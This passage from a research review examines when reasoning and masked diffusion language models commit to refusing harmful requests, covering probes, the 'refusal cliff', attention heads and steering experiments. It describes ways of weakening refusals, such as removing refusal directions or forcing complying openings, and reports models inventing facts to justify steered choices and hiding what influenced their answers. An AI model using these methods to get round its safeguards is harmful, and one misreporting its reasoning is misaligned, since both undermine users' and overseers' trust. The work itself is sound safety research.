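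Individual prompts give clearer evidence. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for prompts where the standard deviation was at least 0.43 overall but averaged no more than 0.03 within chains. On such a prompt, two chains might always lead to refusal and the other three always to compliance. If each answer were simply a refusal or not, and the chain had no influence, fewer than one prompt in a million would show this pattern by chance. They found at least 32 such prompts for each of the two models they examined further, so the reasoning must have determined the outcome on these prompts.

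They then resampled some of these prompts sentence by sentence. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation in outcome dropped sharply early in the chain, in many cases after a single sentence, and stayed low. In GPT-OSS-20B, it decreased gradually over the whole chain.

This distilled Llama model wrote the opening sentences that led to opposite outcomes in their other test. Openings for the same request often differed only in whether they presented it as another person's question or as the model's own task. One such pair had average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98. But the opening did not always determine the outcome. Of the 28 openings they report for six requests, 13 had an average score of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, and some of the others led to refusal about as often as compliance.

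The same openings had broadly similar effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The ten that made the Llama model refuse almost every time had average compliance scores of at most 0.33 in the Qwen model, and the three that made the Llama model comply almost every time had scores of at least 0.92. Both models learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the models inherited the same associations between openings and outcomes. The researchers did not test this on DeepSeek-R1 itself.

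Distillation might also explain why the Llama model settles so early. A model that imitates finished chains of thought could learn what deliberation looks like without learning to use it. GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, was trained with reinforcement learning and specifically taught to reason about safety rules. But it is also larger and differs in many other ways, so comparing the two models cannot isolate the cause.

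Other interventions suggest that the decision lies partly outside the text. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction from the activations increased harmful compliance in all four models, although less reliably than in models that do not reason. It also lowered scores on ordinary reasoning tests, typically by 5 to 30 percent. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang and colleagues had a model rewrite its reasoning while they steered it away from refusal, and the rewritten reasoning retained 48 percent of the effect after the steering stopped.

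### Why both findings can be true

The two studies base their main claims about timing on different prompts. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, while Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts for the sentence-by-sentence test because the outcome depended on the chain. The outcome can therefore be predictable before the reasoning starts on most requests, even if it is still open on the hard ones.

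The share of undecided prompts differs greatly between models. The average spread of 0.045 in GPT-OSS-20B would result if 9 percent of prompts split evenly between refusal and full compliance and the rest never varied. The equivalent figure for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is 42 percent. These figures are rough, because many prompts probably vary less than that and some answers comply only in part, but they show how selective the sentence-by-sentence test was for GPT-OSS-20B.

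The timing of the two results can also be consistent. In the earlier example with 40 open prompts out of 100, the average of $4q(1-q)$ is 0.4 before any reasoning. A continuation variance just below 0.2 after the first fifth of the chain would mean roughly half of this uncertainty was gone by then. This is plausible if many chains settle in the first few sentences, as they do in the distilled Llama model, while others stay open longer.

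Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that even when every chain leads to the same outcome, the model could be making its decision during the reasoning and reaching the same one each time. If a model always gets a certain sum right, for example, an observer can predict its answer before it starts, but the model may still need to write out the calculation. To tell whether a predictable refusal depends on the reasoning, researchers have to change or remove the reasoning.

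One remaining difference is that Ri and colleagues forced the model to answer at each cut, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues let it finish reasoning. Using both methods at the same points in the same chains would show how much this matters. Until then, the early stability that Ri and colleagues found is better evidence of what a model would answer if interrupted than of the refusal probability $q$.

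### Decisions about using a tool

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats it as established that researchers can read some answers from a model's activations before reasoning starts. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested this for the choice of whether to call an outside tool, such as a weather service. Like the choice of whether to refuse, it has two outcomes.

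Linear probes trained on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two sets of requests, had an AUROC above 0.90 just before the first reasoning token in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC dipped about 5 percent of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80 percent of the time. As with refusals, some of this success may come from differences between prompts, since one set includes requests with no tools, for which the right choice is obvious from the start.

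To test for a causal role, Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between runs that went on to use a tool and runs that did not. They then steered the models along this direction, using 100 new examples for each condition. At the strongest setting, between 11 and 79 percent of decisions flipped while the models were reasoning. Steering along an unrelated direction with similar strength flipped none.

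This shows that the direction affects the decision, but because the steering continued while the model wrote, it doesn't show that the decision is final before the reasoning starts. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with reasoning than without it. At the strongest setting, 26 to 62 percent of its decisions flipped with reasoning on, compared with 18 to 29 percent with it off. If the reasoning only restated a decision already made, it should not have made the model easier to steer.

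The steered models often wrote reasons to support their new choice. In one example, a user asked for a children's song, but the only available tool controlled the volume. Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music, but when steered, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. On one set of requests where steering pushed this model toward using tools, two language models acting as judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the flipped decisions. They judged that the model had invented facts, default settings or user intentions in 53 of these.

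Esakkiraja and colleagues also probed GPT-OSS-20B. Before the reasoning, the probes again predicted its choice well, but these early predictions matched the final ones less often than in the other two models. This is consistent with Yamaguchi and colleagues' observation that its refusals settled more gradually.

*Why2Speak* (2026) studies another kind of decision, whether to intervene or hold back, and reports almost no early signal. A probe applied before the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.66, barely better than the 0.63 of a classifier that used only text. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.98. Its predictions stayed close to the text classifier's for most of the chain, so the decision appears to have formed late. Models can therefore learn to choose between two actions while they reason, and do not always commit early.

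### Harder tasks and larger models

GPT-OSS-20B can take much longer to settle when it has to work out a solution. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had it navigate a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At many points in its reasoning, they forced it to choose one of four moves. The probability it gave the move it eventually chose rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. It changed its preferred move six times on average before settling, at a median of 49 percent of the way through.

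In 753 decisions where the model explicitly stated its move, the move it preferred when forced to choose had almost always stabilized earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. So even on a task where the reasoning helps determine the answer, the text can make a model look undecided long after its forced answers have stopped changing.

Difficulty also matters in much larger models. *Reasoning Theater* tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. On questions that mainly require recalling facts, probes could often identify the final answer from the start of the reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy started near chance and improved gradually. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, early predictions on the recall questions were more accurate for larger models, perhaps because larger models can answer more of them without reasoning.

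If refusals follow the same pattern, a model would settle early on clearly harmful or harmless requests and later on ambiguous ones. The effect of model size is less obvious. A larger model may recognize more requests immediately, but it may also find more considerations in a difficult case. Ri and colleagues found that refusals and compliant answers were already well separated at the first reasoning token in Qwen3-32B, as in the 8-billion-parameter version. However, they ran resampling tests only on the four main models, none of which has more than about 20 billion parameters.

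Results from frontier models are less detailed. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The models complied fully or partly 21 percent of the time. We can infer little from that rate about when the models commit to refusing. A better test would sample many answers to borderline requests, with reasoning on and off.

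*UtilityBench* (2026) tests whether models answer questions they can handle and decline those they should not attempt. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, declined 79 percent of the questions it should have declined. With a low level of reasoning, it declined 66 percent of them and answered more of the other questions correctly. These are not safety refusals, but three of the four models that Ri and colleagues tested also became more willing to answer after reasoning.

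## Reversals late in a chain of thought

Most of the evidence so far suggests that reasoning models settle early on whether to refuse. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in some models. Their probe measured a strong internal refusal signal until the last few tokens of the chain of thought, where the signal collapsed, and the model then complied. They call this the refusal cliff. It could be a late reversal, or the probe could be measuring something different at those last tokens.

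### The refusal cliff

Yin and colleagues studied ten open reasoning models, including QwQ, Phi-4-Reasoning and several distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained a linear probe to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from compliant responses to harmless ones, using activations at the last token before the answer. The probe was more than 95 percent accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, and called its output the refusal score.

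In models with weak safety training, the score on harmful requests rose gradually and leveled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell abruptly at the template tokens that close the reasoning. In safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, the score fell only slightly there or rose.

Yin and colleagues show the drop in graphs and don't give its average size, but another of their results implies that the score fell below 0.5, on the side of compliance, in at least one model. One intervention more than doubled the score at the last token, which is possible only if the score started below 0.5, since it cannot exceed 1.

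The drop was larger in deeper layers. It did not occur on harmless requests, even though the same tokens close the reasoning there. However, those requests presumably start with lower scores, which have less room to fall. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often.

### Attention heads and a proposed repair

An attention head is a component of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Yin and colleagues isolated each head's output at the cliff and scored it with the probe. They found that a few heads pushed strongly toward compliance and named these refusal suppression heads. Switching off the strongest, with a cutoff of 3 percent, reduced harmful answers to below 10 percent. A cutoff of 10 percent produced the doubled score, but the researchers did not generate answers at that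 setting because removing many heads can make a model's text incoherent.

The result shows that these heads affect whether the model complies, but not that they do so at the cliff, because the intervention changed each head's output at every position, including throughout the reasoning.

Yin and colleagues propose a repair that uses the cliff to choose training data. From about 40,000 safety examples, they selected the 700 on which the score fell furthest between the reasoning and the last token, and fine-tuned the models on those alone. In each cell below, the first number is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the second for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. MMLU-Pro is a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

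| Safety training | Harmful answers to direct requests | Harmful answers to disguised requests | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0%, 31.2% | 19.0%, 38.0% | 42.7%, 45.4% |
| All 40,000 examples | 2.5%, 1.0% | 2.0%, 1.0% | 40.7%, 42.9% |
| 5,600 examples chosen by a language model | 4.0%, 1.5% | 6.5%, 1.8% | 40.8%, 43.7% |
| 700 examples with the largest drops | 5.0%, 3.0% | 6.0%, 6.0% | 41.7%, 44.7% |

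The 700 examples achieved most of the improvement with a slightly smaller loss of general ability. But the comparison doesn't include a randomly chosen set of 700, so it is hard to tell how much the selection method contributed. The benchmarks also leave out harmless requests that a repaired model might wrongly refuse, which is a serious gap because Ri and colleagues found that safety training tends to make reasoning models refuse too much.

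### Whether the decision changes at the cliff

A fall in the refusal score is a reversal only if the refusal probability, $q$, also falls, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does.

The closing tokens are almost the same every time. The current $q$ is an average over the possible next tokens, so when only one token can come next, writing it leaves $q$ unchanged. Near the cliff, the model chooses between ending its reasoning and adding another sentence, and $q$ can change at that point but not over the fixed tokens that follow. If the score keeps falling across those tokens, the probe is measuring something other than $q$.

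The averages support the same conclusion. Before any repair, the distilled Llama model gave harmful answers to 32 percent of direct requests, and Yin and colleagues treat the other 68 percent as refusals. With random sampling, the average $q$ over these requests is therefore 0.68 throughout the reasoning, so an accurate score would not fall on average at the cliff.

The high scores during the reasoning are probably less reliable than the scores at the end, because Yin and colleagues trained the probe only at the last token. Every refusal in its training data answered a harmful request, so the probe may detect harm throughout the reasoning and respond to the coming answer only at the end, just before the model starts writing it. Cao and colleagues saw a similar contrast between the last word of a request and the template tokens after it.

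The position of the closing tokens cannot fully explain the drop, because safer models also write these tokens and show little or no drop. The low score at the end therefore seems to carry information about the coming answer. It remains doubtful whether the model was ever likely to refuse.

The experiment with shortened reasoning also suggests that the change begins earlier. If a model refuses more often when it has to answer sooner, its likely answer is shifting from refusal toward compliance during the reasoning, while the score stays high and flat. Most of the models that Ri and colleagues tested also complied more often as they used more of their reasoning.

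Yang and colleagues, in *First Token Matters*, used a different measurement and found the drop at the start of the chain. They studied the same two distilled models and a larger one. They took refusal directions from ordinary chat models of the same families and measured how strongly activations pointed along them, averaged over all layers. On harmful requests, the reasoning models partly matched the chat models while reading the prompt, then diverged from them at the first generated token. Relative to the average size of the measurements, the gap widened by 189 percent for the Llama model but only 20 percent for the smaller Qwen model. Some widening is expected because a chat model's first token begins its answer, while a reasoning model's begins its reasoning.

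Adding a refusal direction at that first token worked about as well as forcing a safety-related first word, and reduced harmful answers to 7 percent in the Llama model and 15 percent in the Qwen model. Intervening at the start can therefore change many outcomes, even in models that also show a cliff at the end. Yamaguchi and colleagues found more direct evidence of early commitment when they resampled prompts, as the distilled Llama model often settled after a single early sentence. If the same is true of the requests that produce a cliff, few decisions are left to reverse by the closing tokens.

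Researchers could test this directly by resampling from several points where the score is high, just before the reasoning ends, and just after. If $q$ were 0.96 before the model chose to stop reasoning and 0.03 afterward, the decision would have reversed at the end. If $q$ were 0.1 at all of these points, the model would have been likely to comply all along. Researchers would have to choose the runs without looking at how they ended, because $q$ always falls in a set of runs selected for compliance.

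Ri and colleagues' method comes close, but it forces the model to answer at the point where its chain of thought is cut off. Researchers could also repeat the attention-head experiment with the heads switched off only at the closing tokens. If harmful answers became as rare as in the original experiment, that would show that those tokens have a causal role, which the present experiment can't establish.

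*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2026) describes models that first recognize a request as harmful, then override that judgment later in their reasoning and give an unsafe answer. These cases are better candidates for real reversals, because the model samples many new sentences between the first judgment and the answer. But a model that recognizes harm may not have been about to refuse, so researchers would need to resample from the point of the first judgment to know whether refusal was ever likely.

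### Reasoning that keeps a refusal in place

Reasoning can also support refusal. Yang and colleagues, in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered the distilled Llama model away from refusing. The steering worked less often when they kept the model's original reasoning than when the model answered without reasoning. They conclude that the chain of thought counteracts the steering by rebuilding the refusal signal.

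The experiment does not support the word "actively." The model wrote that reasoning before the steering began, so it could not have been a response to the steering. A simpler explanation is that the reasoning contained grounds for refusing, which the model kept using as it wrote its answer. Yang and colleagues noticed that the original reasoning stressed ethical objections and that reasoning written under steering left them out, but they did not check this across all samples or test whether removing the objections would change the outcome.

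This result seems to conflict with the finding that shorter reasoning leads to more refusals in the same model, but the two experiments used different requests. Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model normally refused, so the reasoning they kept in place had already led to a refusal. Yin and colleagues used harmful requests that the model sometimes answered. A chain of thought can strengthen refusal on some requests and weaken it on others, so choosing requests by their outcome determines which effect researchers see.

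### Corrections on factual questions

Comparing what a model writes with what a probe detects is easier for factual questions. *Reasoning Theater* makes this comparison for multiple-choice answers but does not cover refusals. Its probe combined activations from many tokens to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 would finally choose, and averaged 88 percent accuracy on questions that mostly require recall. A probe limited to one token at a time reached only 32 percent, close to chance. Information about a coming answer may therefore be spread over the text, which is another reason for caution about scores computed from each token separately.

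In one example, the question was what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 percent as the model went through the options. At the 38th reasoning step, the model wrote about the difference between the two versions. The text and the probe's prediction then switched to another answer at about the same time.

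The other example asked about the meaning of a historical term. Before the reasoning began, the probe assigned more than 90 percent confidence to one option. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction never changed. The reasoning would have looked undecided to a reader, much like the stance swings that Ri and colleagues found to have no effect on refusals.

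Both examples are hand-picked, but the researchers also counted how often each kind of text appears. They had another language model mark the steps where the reasoning backtracked, reconsidered or reached a sudden realization. They then separated out the responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 percent throughout. These were 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses.

| Model | Marked steps per 100, probe confident throughout | Marked steps per 100, other responses |
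|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.3 | 9.6 |

Expressions of doubt or correction are about twice as common per step in responses where the probe detects real uncertainty as in confident responses. That difference is too small to support the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence. A written correction is only weak evidence that something has changed inside the model.

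It is also unclear whether a model changes its answer before or after it writes a reconsideration. The researchers looked for shifts of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's confidence within ten steps of a marked passage. On the recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote reconsiderations about twice as often after such a shift as at other times. This did not hold on harder science questions, and the results changed considerably with the window size and threshold. A model may sometimes write down a change that has already happened and at other times change its answer because of what it has just written. Distinguishing the two would require changing the text, for example by replacing the correction and resampling what follows.

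Some real reversals should occur even when a probe's confidence is high. The probe for DeepSeek-R1 was well calibrated, so about one in ten of its predictions made with 90 percent confidence should be wrong. Its prediction for the Python question could be one of these.

### Changes after a new user message

Each user reply gives the model new text to respond to, and repeated replies can push its answers steadily in one direction.

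*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) measured reversals in answers to questions, not in refusals. After each answer, the researchers sent a short follow-up such as "Think again" or "You are wrong", and repeated it over nine turns. When Gemini 1.5 Flash was told that it was wrong, its accuracy on math word problems fell from 41.0 percent to a low of 29.1 percent. When the researchers only repeated the question, its accuracy changed by no more than 2.8 points. The follow-ups contained no information about the problem, so the model was responding to the challenge itself.

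He and colleagues then asked whether they could predict from a model's activations that it would change its answer on the next turn. They trained linear probes on a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, and tested them on equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers. With the prompt "Think again", the probes' score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.89 by layer 3 and stayed there. With "You are wrong", it peaked at 0.58 and was between 0.51 and 0.55 in the higher layers, little better than guessing.

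There is only thin evidence that a mild prompt exposes doubt the model already had, while a blunt contradiction causes a change that was not already present. In describing their numbers, He and colleagues call them accuracy in one place and predicted probabilities in another, and they report no error bars. A signal that is complete by layer 3 of 26 may also reflect something simple, such as the type of question or how often the model has already switched. To rule that out, researchers would need to compare changed and unchanged answers to the same question at the same turn.

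Models' own explanations of a changed answer are also unreliable. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* tested eight models on 200 factual questions, each with a document that gave a wrong answer. In one version, the document arrived in a new user message after the model's first answer. In another, a single message contained the document and an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge. The study found 71 cases in which a model accepted the document's answer in one of these versions and rejected it in the other. Because these cases compare separate conversations, they don't show reversals within one answer.

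The reasoning in these pairs was nearly as similar as in pairs with matching conclusions. When asked about Tsutomu Seki's occupation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the same three facts about the Japanese astronomer both times, but accepted the document's claim that he was a politician only once. Part of the similarity comes from the method, however, because the study removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts. Those phrases are the most likely to show why the model chose one source over the other.

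A separate check tested the accuracy of the explanations more directly. An automatic search looked at responses that adopted a wrong answer from the document and flagged those that hid the document's influence by claiming to know the answer independently. It flagged 3.6 to 15.2 percent, depending on the model, but about 40 percent of the flags were mistaken, so the true rates are lower. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest rate, and in one case it invented a village in Nebraska to support the document.

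The models' ratings of their own confidence were somewhat more informative. On obscure facts, a model that gave a lower rating was more likely to accept the document. But the ratings explained only about 2 percent of the variation in whether the model had known the fact beforehand, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the link between confidence and choice reversed between the two versions of the prompt. The study did not include safety refusals, where a model's stated reason may be a rule it learned in training rather than a fact it can recall.

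## Masked diffusion models and the first few steps

In a masked diffusion model, where a refusal appears in the text and when the model commits to it are separate questions. Experiments on LLaDA and Dream suggest that the outcome is easiest to change during the first few denoising steps. It is harder to establish whether the models also commit then, because most of these experiments force words into the answer or steer the model.

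### Where refusal words first appear

In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang and colleagues gave both models harmful requests from two benchmarks, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, along with disguised versions of them. About 97 percent of LLaDA's safe answers to the original requests followed the same apologetic formula, as did 85 to 95 percent of its safe answers to the disguised ones.

The refusals varied so little in wording that the researchers could use "sorry" and "can't" as markers of refusal. They recorded the step and the position at which each word was most often the model's top prediction. The steps fell within the first 8 percent of denoising steps, and the positions within the first 2 to 8 percent, which is at most about ten tokens into a 128-token answer.

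This doesn't show whether step or position matters more, because the two are usually correlated. In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2026) had LLaDA write 128-token answers in 32 steps. The average position of newly accepted tokens rose almost linearly with each step, for both harmful and harmless requests. Dream also tended to work from left to right. Xie and colleagues suggest that a word next to known text is easier to predict than one surrounded by blanks. A refusal word near the start of an answer is therefore usually generated early too.

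### Text in place before the first step

Wang and colleagues varied position while holding time constant by placing one of two short sentences in a blank 128-token answer before denoising began. One sentence refused the request and the other agreed to it, and each was tried at five positions. The model then filled in the rest of the answer. The researchers tested the chat and base versions of LLaDA and Dream. The table gives the percentage of StrongREJECT requests that received a harmful answer.

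| Model and inserted sentence | No insertion | Position 1 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base, refusing | 86.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream base, refusing | 66.5 | 10.9 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 48.6 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA chat, complying | 1.3 | 93.9 | 71.9 | 51.1 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Dream chat, complying | 1.9 | 74.1 | 31.6 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Both sentences had the largest effect at the start of the answer. In LLaDA, they also had a large effect three-quarters of the way through, where the complying sentence raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.3 to 29.7 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that text accepted in the earliest steps affects safety wherever it appears in the answer. This fits LLaDA but not Dream, where a sentence at position 96 changed the rate by only 3 to 6 percentage points. Dream may depend more on the opening of an answer because of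 its autoregressive origins.

A complying sentence inserted near the end also leaves less room for harmful content after it, which may explain some of the decline from left to right in the table. In the sample answers that Wang and colleagues print, LLaDA opened with a refusal, reached the inserted sentence, and then gave the help it had just refused. The judge, a language model that reads the whole answer, counts such a response as harmful. An opening refusal therefore does not guarantee a refusal overall, even in a model that cannot erase it.

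### The claim that the middle matters most

Xie and colleagues ran a similar experiment and reached the opposite conclusion about the effect of position. They inserted a phrase at position 1, 40, 80, 120 or 160 of LLaDA's answers to 100 harmful questions, and the later the phrase came, the more harmful the answers were. When an answer opened with an agreeable phrase, LLaDA often went back to refusing almost immediately. When the phrase was in the middle, LLaDA sometimes began by refusing, then started answering the request to fit the phrase that came next.

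The wording probably explains part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues used the same sentence at every position. The extended version of Xie and colleagues' paper (2025) lists one set of phrases for position 1, which are agreements to help, and another for later positions, which sound like part of instructions already under way. A phrase that implies earlier instructions may favor compliance more strongly than an agreement to help, regardless of position.

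Differences in wording can't explain why harm kept rising between positions 40 and 160, since the phrases used there came from one set. But a masked model fills in text on both sides of a phrase, so when a phrase implies earlier instructions, placing it later leaves more room for the model to write them. Testing both sets of phrases at every position, in answers of the same length, would separate these effects.

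Xie and colleagues also trained one copy of LLaDA to produce refusals between positions 20 and 60, and trained another in the same way to refuse in its opening. They tested both on disguised requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. By their own grading method, the original model gave harmful answers to 65 to 80 percent of these requests, depending on the type of disguise. The rate was 22 to 36 percent for the copy trained to refuse in its opening and 4 to 14 percent for the copy trained to refuse in the middle.

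This is good evidence that training the middle of an answer can make a model safer, but weaker evidence that the model commits to refusing or complying there. Many methods of defeating safeguards target the start of an answer, so a later refusal may work only because those methods don't affect it. The trained refusals also contained a marker that ends the answer, which limited how much harmful text could follow.

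The two groups agree more about time than about position. Both inserted their text before step 1, so a phrase at position 80 was in the middle of the answer but present from the start of denoising. Without the insertion, LLaDA would usually fill that position much later. Neither group tested whether a word accepted midway through denoising matters more or less than one accepted at the start.

### One refusal word at different steps

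Wang and colleagues tested timing more directly by intervening at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 on a mixture of 100 original and disguised requests. If "sorry" or "can't" was the top prediction at any blank position at the chosen step, they made the sampler accept it immediately at the first such position. Otherwise, they left the answer alone.

In the base models, accepting a refusal word in the first few steps reduced harmful answers, but accepting it after step 8 left the rate of harmful answers close to that of unmodified decoding. The chat models gave few harmful answers when the intervention came early and more when it came later, with the rate close to the unmodified level by steps 16 to 32. Wang and colleagues call this shallow-step alignment, by analogy with the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues found in autoregressive models.

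The intervention happens only when the model already predicts a refusal word, so its effect might also fade because the model predicts such words less often at later steps. Suppose accepting the word always prevents a harmful answer, but the model predicts it in 40 of 100 answers at step 2 and in only 4 at step 32. Intervening could then prevent up to 40 harmful answers at step 2 but no more than 4 at step 32, even though the word is equally effective at both steps. The word's position also changes, because it has to go further back once the sampler has filled the front of the answer.

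Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *DiffuGuard* by forcing "Sorry" into the first position, whatever the model predicted. They gave LLaDA disguised harmful requests and had it write 128 tokens in 64 steps. They inserted the word at a step between 1 and 32. Forcing it early reduced harmful answers by about 22.6 percentage points more than forcing it midway.

Li and colleagues call the underlying pattern denoising-path dependence. A token accepted early becomes permanent context for every later step. By step 32, about half the answer is already in place, so a single forced word has less influence among the dozens already there. It may also replace an opening word that the rest of the text was generated to follow. The same reasoning applies beyond refusals. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that certain prompt tokens influence LLaDA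 most in the early steps, and less as the answer fills in.

In a related test, Li and colleagues fixed the opening words of the answer from the start. A few complying words raised the rate of harmful answers to direct requests by 76.9 percentage points, while "Sorry" lowered the rate on disguised requests by 24.3 points. In the main tests, LLaDA gave harmful answers to only about 24 percent of disguised requests, so a refusal word could hardly have lowered the rate further. The difference between the two results therefore doesn't show that complying words have three times the effect.

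The four insertion experiments vary different things:

| Experiment | Position of the inserted text | When it enters the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, whole sentence | Five positions, same wording | Before step 1 |
| Xie and colleagues, phrase | Five positions, wording differs at the first | Before step 1 |
| Wang and colleagues, single word | Wherever the model already predicts it | One of seven steps |
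| Li and colleagues, single word | Always the first | One of six steps |

Only the last of these comparisons varies the time while keeping the word and its position constant. Repeating that comparison at a position the model has not yet filled would show how much of the effect depends on overwriting an accepted opening.

### Steering early and steering late

Shnaidman and colleagues intervened on LLaDA's activations instead of its text. They removed the refusal direction during some denoising steps but not others. LLaDA wrote its answers in blocks, so they could also restrict the removal to the first block.

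Steering in the first few steps of each block made the answers much less safe, and each additional step contributed less than the one before. Steering in only the last few steps had little effect until the range extended back to fairly early steps. Steering at the start of the first block alone worked about as well as steering at the start of every block. When the researchers steered at regular intervals, the effect leveled off at about one step in five, and they infer from this that the first step accounts for most of the effect.

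LLaDA computes new activations at every step, so steering at step 1 alone can affect later steps only through the tokens accepted in that first step. Early steering is therefore similar to forcing words into the answer, except that the model chooses the words.

Most of the effect came from steering the activations at the prompt's tokens, and steering only those at the answer's tokens did almost nothing. This suggests that the tendency to refuse comes mainly from how the model represents the request, which it recomputes at every step. That representation shapes the first words the sampler accepts, and those words constrain the rest. Late steering can change the representation just as much, but few blanks are left for it to influence.

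Another experiment by Li and colleagues points to the early steps without forcing any words or altering any activations. They changed only which tokens LLaDA's sampler accepted, not how many it accepted at each step, by mixing a random number into the confidence score that ranks the predictions. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2026) divides the sampler's task into these two choices.

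| How the sampler ranks predictions | Harmful answers to disguised requests | Accuracy on math problems |
|---|---|---|
| By confidence alone | 23.95% | 74.68% |
| At random | 20.65% | 63.91% |
| 30 percent random weight throughout | 21.00% | 67.55% |
| 30 percent at first, falling to zero | 21.00% | 71.65% |

Randomizing the order in which LLaDA accepts its predictions reduced harmful answers as much when the randomness faded out as when it lasted throughout, and fading it out lowered accuracy less. Randomizing the later steps therefore added no safety on these requests. The effect is only about 3 percentage points, so the order accounts for a small part of LLaDA's harmful answers.

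Li and colleagues think that ranking by confidence can discard refusal words that are only slightly less probable than complying ones. They examined the first three steps for a few disguised requests. At layer 27 of LLaDA's 32 layers, refusing and complying words were both highly probable, at different positions. By the output layer, the predictions more clearly favored either refusing or complying. If this pattern holds more widely, some of the competition between refusing and complying happens within a single step, before the sampler accepts any words.

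The full DiffuGuard method also checks the first block and regenerates parts that look unsafe. Li and colleagues report that it improves safety in both models. Lee, Han and Kim (2026) found in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* that it made LLaDA safer but Dream less safe. Across three types of attempt to elicit harmful answers from Dream on JailbreakBench, the average success rate rose from 18.5 percent with no defense to 42.2 percent with DiffuGuard. The two groups used different generation settings, which may explain the conflicting results.

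### Refusal signals that fade

To find out why unmodified models sometimes fail to refuse, Wang and colleagues tracked the predictions at blank positions. For each model, they first compiled a list of refusal words, which the chat version predicted more strongly than the base version in the first eight steps and first eight positions when both received harmful requests. They then removed words also common in responses to programming tasks.

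The refusal mass of a blank position is the total probability that the model gives to the listed words there:

$$m_{\text{ref}}^{i}(t) = \sum_{v \in V_{\text{ref}}} p(x_0^i = v \mid x_t)$$

Here $V_{\text{ref}}$ is the list, $i$ is the position and $x_t$ is the partly filled answer at step $t$. If the model gives "sorry" a probability of 0.20, "cannot" 0.10, "unable" 0.02 and every other listed word 0, the refusal mass is 0.32.

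The researchers call a refusal signal active when this mass exceeds a threshold they based on the programming tasks. The threshold is very low, at 0.00589 for LLaDA and 0.00221 for Dream. Persistence is the longest run of consecutive steps in which the signal is active before the sampler fills the position. The next table covers the first 16 positions of each answer.

| Final answer | A refusal word is the top prediction at some step | The sampler accepts a refusal word | Mean persistence |
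|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

In almost every unsafe answer, a refusal word was at least briefly the top prediction for some position near the beginning. The appearance of such a word therefore barely helps predict whether an answer will be safe, but its persistence differs by a factor of three or four between safe and unsafe answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that unsafe answers often result from refusal signals that fade before the sampler accepts them.

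The 98 percent figure probably overstates how often LLaDA came close to refusing. The word list behind it includes ordinary words such as "but", "information" and "provide", and programming tasks are a poor check for this because they seldom call for such words. It is also enough for one listed word to be the top prediction at any of 16 positions, at any step.

Refusing may also cause some of the long persistence. Once the sampler has accepted "sorry", the model is likely to predict "can't" or "assist" at nearby blanks and keep predicting those words until the sampler fills the blanks, which would add to the persistence of a refusal already under way. The comparison would be fairer if it counted only the steps before the sampler accepts the first refusal word anywhere in the answer.

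A fading refusal signal is also not necessarily a reversal, because the researchers sorted these answers by how they ended. The refusal probability $q$ could have been low throughout, even when "sorry" was the top prediction at one position. A better comparison would take answers with equally strong refusal signals at an early step, such as step 4, and count how many end in refusal.

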